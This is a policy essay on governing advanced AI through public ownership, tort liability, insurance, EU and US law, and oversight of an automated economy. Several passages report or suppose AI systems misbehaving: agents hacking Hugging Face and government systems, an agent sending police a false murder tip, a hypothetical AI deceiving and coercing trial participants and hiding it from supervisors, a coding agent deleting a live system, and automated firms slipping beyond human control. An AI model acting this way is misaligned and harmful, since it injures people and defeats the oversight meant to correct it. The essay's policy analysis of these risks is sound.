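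*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes the project as an effort to close the gap with American and Chinese AI, although the chips will still come from America. The three largest sites would have at least 100,000 chips each. Even with chips from 2023, one of these sites could exceed the consortium's proposed cap in seven hours. The EU says that AI developed there will follow its standards on safety and ethics, which gives the public some influence over the results. But if the plan succeeds, more developers will be competing in the AI race.

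In an interview with *TIME* in September, President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies but said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The US government already owns 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Politicians were asking at the time whether ordinary Americans would benefit from the industry's enormous valuations. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

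A 5 percent government stake in OpenAI would share some of the profits with the public, but would not by itself let the government decide what the company trains. It could also make the government less willing to regulate the company, a conflict of interest that Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety rule took $100 billion off OpenAI's value, the government's stake would lose $5 billion.

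In the same interview, Trump warned that AI companies could face unacceptable penalties if their agents broke into government systems. Here the government is directing private firms, though so far only by threat. He also repeated his opposition to regulation, so companies would have to guess what he might punish.

| Project | Kind of public control | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Public funding of computing power | Bids closed, no winners announced |
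| US stake in OpenAI | Public ownership, but too small for control | Discussed |
| US penalties for rogue agents | Government direction of private companies | Threatened |
| The MAGIC consortium | A single international developer | Proposed in 2023, not created |

Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer takes the opposing view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he points out that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control. That pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether the government should control AI. The United States gave its government a monopoly over nuclear materials in 1946, for example, and few people now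 think that private companies should have been free to trade in them.

If one country nationalised AI development, the race between its companies would end, but the race between states would probably intensify. Barnett and Scher consider a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They think it would make safeguards easier to apply and keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but they rate the risks of war, a lasting bad regime and losing control of AI as high. They rate the risk of losing control as equally high under today's lightly regulated private development, and the risks of war and a lasting bad regime as lower. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour a worldwide halt, but they show that the case for public control depends heavily on including rival states.

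### Accidents without competitors

Hendrycks and colleagues' chapter on accidents inside organisations includes evidence against their own remedy of public control. It describes two accidents at state-run sites that did not have to win customers. In April 1986, an inadequately prepared night shift mishandled a safety test at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, and the explosions spread radioactive material across much of Europe. In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Investigators blamed a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

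The cases are less clear-cut than the overview suggests. The Sverdlovsk laboratory was working on weapons for the Cold War, a competition between states. At Chernobyl, the test fell to the night shift because a grid controller in Kyiv wanted the reactor to keep supplying electricity during the day. State managers also have targets and deadlines, and ministers would still press a public AI developer to finish its next model even if it had no competitors.

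Chernobyl also weakens the argument about externalities. The Soviet state owned the plant, yet much of the fallout landed in countries that had no say in how the plant was run. An international developer would at least give its member states a say if they had real power over its safety decisions.

The owner of a laboratory can hide an accident if it also controls the investigation, as happened at Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to be secretive too, with separate teams, systems cut off from the internet, and confidentiality agreements that staff could go to prison for breaking. These measures would make theft harder, but they would also make accidents easier to hide. The precedent offered for such secrecy is the Manhattan Project, which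 employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Its secrecy was imperfect, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

Even so, a public monopoly could be safer than a race. Suppose each of five private developers independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes one is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). A single public developer that was no more careful than each of them would lower the total risk to 10 percent, because there would be only one developer. The race would be safer only if the public developer were more than about four times as likely to cause a catastrophe as each private company.

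The calculation leaves out the contribution of rivals, who may notice a flaw that the monopoly has missed or find a better safety technique. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories with independent scientific direction. That would restore some variety, but it would make security harder and might bring back a little of the rivalry.

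### Concentrated power

Governments that fear terrorism may keep powerful AI in the hands of a trusted minority. In the overview's chapter on misuse, Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that this "could easily become an overcorrection". Dictators have always needed many people to watch and police everyone else, but with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons they would need far fewer. A regime that relies on AI might also survive the death of its leader, which is often when dictatorships fall. Even a well-meaning authority could lock in the values of its time. The overview gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained on the moral views of the 1960s.

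These dangers come from concentrated control, whether the owner is a state or a company. To address them, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a "democratically accountable body" under strong checks and balances, but they do not say who would elect or dismiss it. The later consortium proposal, *Taking control* (2023) by Miotti and Akash Wasil, is not much clearer. It promises democratic oversight of the project, but innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts judged it safe and beneficial. Voters would influence that decision only through their governments, and many governments do not hold free elections.

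A charter could make power harder to seize by making it easier to stop the project than to expand it. If 15 of 20 member states had to approve each more capable model, any six could block it. The rule would protect against a reckless majority, but not against a host country that sent soldiers into the building. Splitting the computers between several countries would reduce that risk.

### Moving the burden to the state

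These checks deal with a government that abuses its power, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how a government could stop serving its people without anyone seizing power. States have educated their citizens and extended political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue often depend less on their people, who then have less influence. AI could make almost every state less dependent on its people, because it can produce the wealth and do the work of officials and police.

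Using the state to correct an automated economy makes people rely more on the state. If AI does most of the work and the government distributes the proceeds, people lose economic influence over the government, and the government gains economic power over them. Suppose one government raises 80 percent of its revenue from people's work and 20 percent from its own AI, and another does the reverse. If a general strike cuts earnings by a quarter, the first government loses 20 percent of its revenue and the second loses only 5 percent, so the second can hold out much longer before it has to respond to the strikers.

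Keeping AI companies private does not avoid this problem. A government funded by taxes on their profits would need its citizens' work as little as one that owned the companies, and the companies themselves would gain great political influence. Public ownership makes the government's dependence on AI companies more direct, but the problem arises in both cases because people's work no longer funds the state.

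One reply is to build strong democratic checks before the money arrives. Norway was a well-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so it has not faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Another option is to pay the proceeds directly to citizens, which would give them their own claim to the money. Alaska has done this with part of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, however, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. For such a payment to protect people from their government, the government must be unable to cut it.

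Kulveit and colleagues recommend faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes, as well as AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. They doubt that more voting is enough. Elections can continue while politicians rely on AI for advice they cannot check, and a more direct democracy would be more exposed to AI systems that shape public opinion. Timing matters because citizens can demand checks most effectively while the state still depends on them. But a government that is racing other states has a strong incentive to build the AI before the checks are in place and only promise to add them later.

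### The race to use the models

A single public developer could end the race to build frontier models if the ban on other developers held, but companies and ministries would still compete to use the models. The businesses in the "Autonomous Economy" story would automate just as eagerly no matter who had trained the AI.

Hausenloy and colleagues exempt systems for narrow tasks, such as detecting fraud, from the ban. They expect the consortium's own general-purpose AI, once it is safe, to automate a large fraction of the work people now do, and they count this among the benefits to share. Their plan would delay this automation, perhaps for many years, and then supply it to all members at the same time. The EU's gigafactories may speed up automation sooner, since businesses and public authorities will be able to run models there as well as train them.

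States would also still compete with one another in how they use AI. Two governments could own equal shares in the same developer and still automate their ministries and armies as fast as they could because each feared the other.

A monopoly could nevertheless impose the same limits on every customer, which competing developers cannot do. If a company today refuses to let its model make final decisions about loans, a bank can go to another supplier. Under a monopoly, a bank that wanted to automate those decisions would have to use an older or weaker model. Whether the monopoly set such limits would depend on its instructions. Sweden's state alcohol monopoly exists to limit drinking rather than maximise profits, whereas many state lotteries advertise heavily because governments want the revenue. An AI monopoly would probably behave more like the lotteries if its member states had come to rely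 on its income.

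## Legal liability for AI developers

A government can make AI developers pay for the harm they cause instead of owning them or writing detailed rules for them. Each developer still decides how careful to be, but if it expects to pay, it will spend on safety as long as another dollar of care saves more than a dollar of damages. It will probably insure itself against the remaining risk, and because insurers charge more for riskier products, its prices will reflect the danger. A careless rival then faces higher costs, so it gains less by neglecting safety. Damages also grow with the harm, unlike the fines in California and New York, which have a fixed maximum.

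Hendrycks and colleagues want this duty to fall on the developers and providers of general-purpose AI, because they have the most control over the systems and are often best placed to fix them. They add that, whatever form liability takes, companies should be liable for harm they could have averted through more careful development, testing or standards. This is a weaker demand than strict liability.

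Bengio and colleagues ask regulators to clarify how existing law applies and to hold developers accountable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This includes harm that foreseeably results from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict, so a developer could not avoid liability by saying it did not expect what its model did. A developer would also be liable if the claims in its safety case later proved false.

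### What a claimant must prove

Tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, offers several kinds of claim that differ mainly in what the injured person has to prove. The table uses the example of an AI system that misses a patient's tumour.

| | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for dangerous activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault or defect | The developer did not take reasonable care | The product was defective | Neither |
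| Causation | The carelessness caused the injury | The defect caused the injury | The activity caused the injury |
| What the patient might have to show | The developer skipped a test that a careful company would have run | The system was less safe than people are entitled to expect | The system's error delayed the treatment and made the illness worse |

Lawyers often call product liability "strict" as well, because the claimant need not prove carelessness. But the claimant must still prove a defect, which can be almost as hard. In many American states, a claimant who argues that a product's design is defective has to show that the maker could have used a safer one.

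Strict liability in the narrower sense applies to activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. He thinks frontier AI belongs in this category. Porcaro (2026) agrees in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, arguing that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

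Competition weakens negligence liability because courts consider what other companies do when they decide what counts as reasonable care. If every developer cuts its testing from six months to six weeks, six weeks starts to look normal. Judges can reject an industry's usual practice, as an American appeals court did in 1932 when it held a tugboat company liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugboat owners provided them. But the claimant still has to identify a precaution that would have prevented the injury. According to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of his research, choosing not to build or deploy the AI system does not count as such a precaution under current American law.

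### The price of removing human checks

Suppose a firm gains $1 million by removing human checks from its decisions, and the extra errors cost other people $3 million. If the firm were certain to pay for the full harm, it would keep the checks. If it pays only with probability *p*, its expected payment is *p* × $3 million, which exceeds the gain only when *p* is above one third.

Liability deters a firm from removing checks only if the expected bill exceeds the savings, and the firm pays only if the harm is discovered, someone sues and the suit succeeds. Suppose removing the checks causes $3 million in harm, 60 percent of the harm comes to light, half of the people who discover it sue, and 60 percent of those who sue win. The chance of paying is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 18 percent, and the expected bill is $540,000. If strict liability raised the success rate in court to 90 percent, the chance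 of paying would rise to 27 percent and the expected bill to $810,000, but the firm would still gain by removing the checks. At that success rate, courts could deter the firm by awarding about a quarter more than the harm, but they would have to award 3.7 times the harm to make the expected bill equal to it.

The assumption that much of the harm stays hidden is realistic. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agent had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic apparently found out only months later, while searching its logs.

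The firm may also be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. If it can pay only $1.5 million before going bankrupt, it has no reason to care about the other half of the harm, and the chance of having to pay must be two thirds, rather than one third, to deter it. If it can pay $1 million or less, even certain liability will not deter it. Character.AI, a chatbot company that has faced lawsuits over harm to young users, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Whatever the cause, anyone with a claim against a bankrupt company has to compete with its other creditors.

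### Paying for a disaster before it happens

Even rich companies could not pay the damages for the largest harms. Weil's example in Noema is an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. A still larger disaster would cost the company nothing more, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He combines strict liability with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so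 ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.

The accident also shows that the company deployed a system that would deceive people. Suppose the court finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The court would award the expected cost, $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion), as punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant. The company would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or close the courts.

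American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure. If the jury put it at 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and at 2 percent they would rise to $20 billion. Weil replies that every regulator has to estimate the same risk, at least implicitly, and that a jury has more evidence because the system has already failed once. This is a fair answer, though a regulator can revise a bad estimate more easily than a court can.

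A deeper problem is that the company pays only if a smaller accident gives warning of the risk and leads to a successful suit. If that happens in only one such deployment in ten, the company's expected punitive damages are $200 million for a risk valued at $2 billion. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works poorly if developers expect few warnings. It could also encourage them to prevent small, visible accidents without reducing the chance of a large one. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

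Courts also cannot set a rule until a case arrives, and if AI improves very quickly, the first cases may not finish in time to influence anyone. Weil therefore wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, since the expectation of liability changes a company's behaviour more than the eventual award does. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. An overconfident developer would then have to persuade an insurer, or investors willing to put up the money, that a model's risk was acceptable before deploying it.

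Weil prefers liability to regulation partly because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. A rule can require known precautions, but a company that must pay for every accident has a reason to look for better ones. For the same reason, he rejects as a model for AI the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made American nuclear operators buy insurance but capped their liability. Engineers know how to run a reactor safely, whereas AI developers would be taking risks they don't yet know how to control, and a cap would shift those risks to everyone else.

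### Insurers who would rather not

Insurers have begun to move away from the role Weil gives them. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general business policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. Some, including W. R. Berkley, have drafted much broader exclusions of their own.

Insurers are cautious because one AI failure could cause losses for many customers at once. An insurer with 10,000 business customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI error, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the errors are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $130 million, so it can set its premiums with confidence. But if all the customers use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance a year that it fails for all of them at once, the average cost is the same but the insurer could have to pay $10 billion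 in a single year, which could bankrupt it.

If insurers exclude AI from their coverage and the law doesn't require insurance, a business can still deploy AI uninsured, and the victims bear more of the risk. Where insurance is mandatory, an exclusion works almost like a ban, because nobody can deploy a system that no insurer will cover. A legislature that adopted Weil's requirement would therefore give insurers a veto over AI models. That might slow a reckless developer, but insurers care only about losses that somebody can claim for.

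### European law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people suing for negligence over AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Concern about competition therefore weakened a remedy for competitive pressure, as it also did in the delay to human oversight.

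The summer's hacks revived the argument over liability, and in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted the rules to cover testing and development as well as finished products. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system.

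EU member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and does not require proof of carelessness. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a company can also be liable for faulty updates, or for failing to supply security updates, as long as it controls the software. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament. In Germany, consumers will also be able to claim for lost data, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

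The Directive eases the claimant's burden of proof. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company must then prove otherwise. This could help a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system.

The Directive is much less useful against automation. It covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand must pay if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses their money. A family wrongly refused a mortgage by an automated lender therefore has no claim under the Directive. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used the Directive against OpenAI. It applies to products that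 a company has put on the market, so it is unclear whether it covers an agent that escapes during an internal test.

### American bills and lawsuits

On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a safety commitment at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". An injured person cannot sue over a promise of that kind. Members of Congress have put forward several proposals that would give victims firmer rights, and one that would limit them:

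- *The AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Claims could rest on a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken promise or strict liability. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that they could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent.
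- *A bill on rogue agents* from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would cover both civil and criminal liability for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. Developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.
- *The CLAIM Act*, which Lori Trahan drafted in the House, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
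- *A shield for developers* from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect them from civil suits when licensed professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products. PYMNTS reports that a developer would first have to publish a model card, a description of the model, and its main design specifications.

Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so the Hawley-Murphy bill demands less of developers than strict liability would. At the Senate hearing where Hawley presented his plans, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for people. Lummis's bill would leave the doctor or lawyer, like the overworked reviewer, to take the blame for a system that others built.

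Congress may soon be more willing to act. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

Courts are already considering AI developers' liability, before Congress has legislated on it. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a judge allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot's developer to proceed (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

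The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they accuse the company of harming children, giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging suicide and violence, and releasing agents that hacked other companies. They also claim that it misled people about how well it tests its products. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

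Unlike an injured person's claim, these suits rely on consumer protection law, so a state can often win by proving that a company deceived the public, without tracing a particular injury to a particular conversation. This makes them more suitable for harm spread thinly over many people. They still require wrongdoing, however, and a company does not deceive anyone by accurately describing a product that its customers use to replace staff.

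A suit against one company can also lead to rules for its rivals, because a company that has to pay for safety measures has good reason to want its competitors to pay for them too. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram in a settlement with nearly every state. The settlement did not bind other companies, so Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

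### A thousand firms

Now suppose that a thousand firms each remove their human checks. Each gains $1 million and adds $3 million of harm, so together they gain $1 billion and cost other people $3 billion. The harm from all the firms is mixed together, so no victim can tell which firm caused their share.

A claimant in a civil case must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Here the chance that any particular firm caused it is one in a thousand. Every claim therefore fails, so each firm expects to pay nothing, and all of them remove the checks. Strict liability would not help, because the victim would still have to prove causation. Weil's punitive damages would not help either, because a court can add them only once a claimant has won.

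The problem is worse if the harm appears only after many firms have acted. If a country would lose the ability to train loan officers once 600 of the thousand firms stopped employing them, and all thousand stopped, each could truthfully say that the loss would have happened without it. Courts have faced this problem on a smaller scale. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, an influential guide to the law, gives the example of three people who lean on a parked car until it rolls off a cliff, where any two would have been enough, and treats each as a cause. But it also allows courts to excuse a party whose contribution was trivial, and each of the thousand firms would argue that its own was.

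Competitive pressure between developers creates the same difficulty. Weil imagines that Meta releases an open model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, OpenAI rushes in response, and OpenAI's next system harms someone. Tort law can make OpenAI pay for having rushed, but Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for contributing to the accident by giving OpenAI a reason to rush.

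Weil would tax emissions to address climate change, because the harm is diffuse and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. He prefers liability for AI because he expects its harms to be more concentrated and easier to trace to a particular system. He is probably right about the accidents he has in mind, but the harms of gradual automation are much more like those of climate change.

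### Dividing the bill by market share

The best-known exception to the rule on causation comes from a case about DES, a drug that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out which one had made the pills their mothers took.

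In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let the daughters sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the pills in question. A company with 10 percent of the market would pay 10 percent of the damages in each case. Over many cases, its payments would roughly match the harm it had caused.

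Under this rule, each of the thousand firms would owe a thousandth of the $3 billion in harm, or $3 million, which is three times its gain. A firm that kept its human checks would owe nothing, so each firm would do better to keep them. Liability can therefore work even when the harm from many firms is mixed together, if a court knows the total harm and can divide it fairly.

Courts have rarely divided liability among manufacturers by market share. Some did so for the drug DES, which was chemically the same whoever made it and caused a recognisable disease, and records showed roughly how much each company had sold. New York's highest court refused in 2001 to extend the approach to handgun makers, partly because guns are not identical and the makers did not all sell them in equally risky ways. Automated decisions vary even more. One bank may let AI refuse small overdrafts while another lets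 it set its entire lending policy, and there is no common unit for comparing the two.

A state could sue the developers instead, because only a few of them supply the thousand firms. Forty-six American states did something similar when they sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay them about $206 billion over 25 years. The states didn't have to establish which company's cigarettes had made each smoker ill. But they accused the companies of hiding what they knew about the dangers, and they had hospital bills as evidence of their costs. A developer has neither lied nor sold a defective product if its model does a loan officer's job well and it says so openly.

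Climate cases have tested whether a claimant can make one contributor pay for its small share of a worldwide harm. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked the German energy company RWE to pay 0.47 percent of the cost of protecting his town from a swollen glacial lake, matching its estimated share of historical industrial emissions. In 2025 a German appeals court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable, even for harm far from its power stations, but dismissed the claim because it considered the danger to his house too small.

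That judgment gives some hope to victims of diffuse harm. But carbon dioxide mixes evenly in the atmosphere, and scientists can calculate a company's emissions from its production records. Even with these advantages, the case lasted almost ten years and ended without payment. No comparable record shows how much of a country's lost skill any one bank or developer has caused.

### Funds that pay without a culprit

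A compensation fund can pay people without first finding a responsible company. In the United States, a federal fund financed by a tax on coal can pay miners with black lung disease when no mine operator is available to pay, for instance because their employer has closed. Another American fund, financed by a small tax on each vaccine dose, compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without requiring them to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

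An AI fund could work in a similar way. If it collected $3 million from each of the thousand firms, it could compensate the victims in full. Whether it also deterred automation would depend on how it collected the money. A charge for each automated decision would discourage automation without requiring proof of harm. A flat fee on every firm, including those that kept their checks, would compensate people without giving any firm a reason to change.

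Both American funds still require a claimant with an injury that a doctor can recognise. The fund's managers would also have to decide how to compensate for a loss shared by a whole profession or country. Money could pay for retraining, but only if enough people could still do the work and teach it.

### Losses that the law does not count

Many of the harms the overviews describe may not count as legal injuries. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school in the town and forced them to cut their fees. The court ruled that losing money to fair competition gave them no claim. The same principle still applies to a translator who loses her clients to an AI system. Her loss is real, but she cannot sue the developer for making a cheaper product. Allowing such a claim would let any business sue a competitor for taking its customers.

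Lost bargaining power is an even harder basis for a legal claim. Workers may accept lower pay because their employer could replace them with AI, even if it never does. Voters may lose influence because the state no longer depends on their taxes. A doctor who can no longer find a growth without AI assistance has lost a skill, but only the patient whose cancer she misses has a claim, probably against the doctor or her hospital.

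Legislatures can recognize new kinds of legal injury, as they did for breaches of privacy. A statute might give workers a right to compensation when an employer automates their jobs, and severance pay already does something like this. It is much harder to imagine a right to live in a country whose people still know how to run it. Everyone would hold that right equally, and no court could put a price on one person's share.

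Liability may even push deployers towards more automation. Once AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, a hospital that relies on its doctors risks a negligence suit from every patient whose illness the AI would have caught. Its insurer may also charge more to cover doctors' judgement than to cover the AI's. Kahn suggests that strict liability for developers might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. If a developer has to pay for any harm a bank causes with its model, it may decide to run the bank itself so that it gets the profits as well as the risk.

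## A public body to watch the automated economy

Critch and Russell proposed in 2023 that at least one institution watch the automated economy as a whole, because companies that each look harmless could still do damage through their dealings with one another. Courts need an injury and a defendant before they can act, and this proposal is meant for harm that has no defendant.

### The production web

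Their story of how this might happen begins with "management assistant" software, which analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them, and they automate most of their own work. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software itself. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, goods get cheaper, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. Companies that insist on keeping human workers fail because they cannot match their rivals' prices.

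In Critch and Russell's "production web" scenario, automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they close deals faster. Eventually a group of them in materials, property, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing can supply all its own needs. The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. They leave no paper trail that an auditor can easily follow, and even their board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time the answer is clear, everyone depends on the web for basic needs, and it goes on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the best ending, people shut it down and live through decades of economic dislocation.

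That ending could happen only if robots could build almost anything and shareholders and governments failed for years to replace a company's management. Companies only need to want cheap, fast suppliers for the earlier steps to happen, and most companies already want them.

The web of automated companies stops needing outside suppliers while it is still selling cheap goods to everybody, so prices and living standards would look excellent until late in the process. A fall in the companies' dependence on people would be a better early warning. Suppose they spend $100 billion a year, including $30 billion on wages and $40 billion on suppliers that people run. They then depend on people for 70 percent of their inputs. If those sums fall to $2 billion and $8 billion while total spending stays the same, the figure drops to 10 percent. National statistical offices already publish tables of what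 each industry buys from every other, but the tables group companies by what they make rather than by who runs them.

### Regulation, oversight and a new discipline

Critch and Russell set out three needs, the most familiar of which is to regulate algorithms much as governments regulate food and drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration relies on classifying and testing products, and on shops and pharmacies keeping legible records. A regulator of algorithms could classify them with something like the Unified Modeling Language, the standard diagrams software engineers use to show how a system works, including the steps that involve people.

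Regulating one product at a time works for lead in food because people eat only so much, so a low enough limit for each food keeps the total safe. Nothing similar caps the number of tasks a country hands over to AI. A regulator could approve a thousand algorithms, each correctly judged safe, and still miss the loss they cause together.

Critch and Russell therefore also want one or more institutions to oversee what they call the "algorithmic economy" worldwide. These institutions would watch for production webs and judge whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy. The paper leaves open whether the information would go to the whole public, government agencies, an international non-governmental organisation or a professional standards body.

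They still need a technical discipline that combines control theory (the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state), operations research, economics, law and political theory. Without it, the institution might collect a lot of data but be unable to tell a dangerous pattern from an efficient one.

The flash crash of 2010 gives some idea of how long this takes in a single market. US regulators took nearly five months to publish their full account of a crash that lasted minutes. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered exchanges and brokers to build a single record of every order, but brokers only began reporting to it in 2020. Share trading already had a national regulator and fairly standard records, and an institution that watched the whole economy would start without either.

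### What reports on computing would show

Critch and Russell suggest that companies supply the data by producing auditable reports on their use of computing and communications, as they already do for money and controlled substances. They think audits of individual companies will not be enough. When a lender changes its software, an auditor can check whether it works as claimed, but not whether a hundred other lenders have just made the same change, or how their systems react to one another. There may be no single company that is responsible for preventing the resulting harm, or even able to notice it.

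Their paper quotes Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted US companies to report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips and models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Thresholds like these cover developers but not most deployers, such as a lender that needs only six chips to decide all its loans.

When companies rent AI, the provider has a record of their use. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 14 expert interviews, points out that the reasoning of the most capable AI agents runs through a small number of cloud providers. Those providers could report how much AI each industry uses without naming their customers. The reports would leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, which would give the customers with most to hide a reason to switch to such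 models.

Totals of computing use also do not show what the computing was for, since refusing a mortgage can take as much computing as drafting a long sales brochure. A useful report would have to include the purpose, which a cloud provider often does not know and the customer may prefer to keep private.

Bollinger and colleagues also propose an international monitoring body independent of AI developers, but its main purpose would be to catch individual AI systems that act outside human control. In one of their examples, from December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. In the production web scenario, each system could do only what it was told, so a search for systems that disobey their instructions might find nothing.

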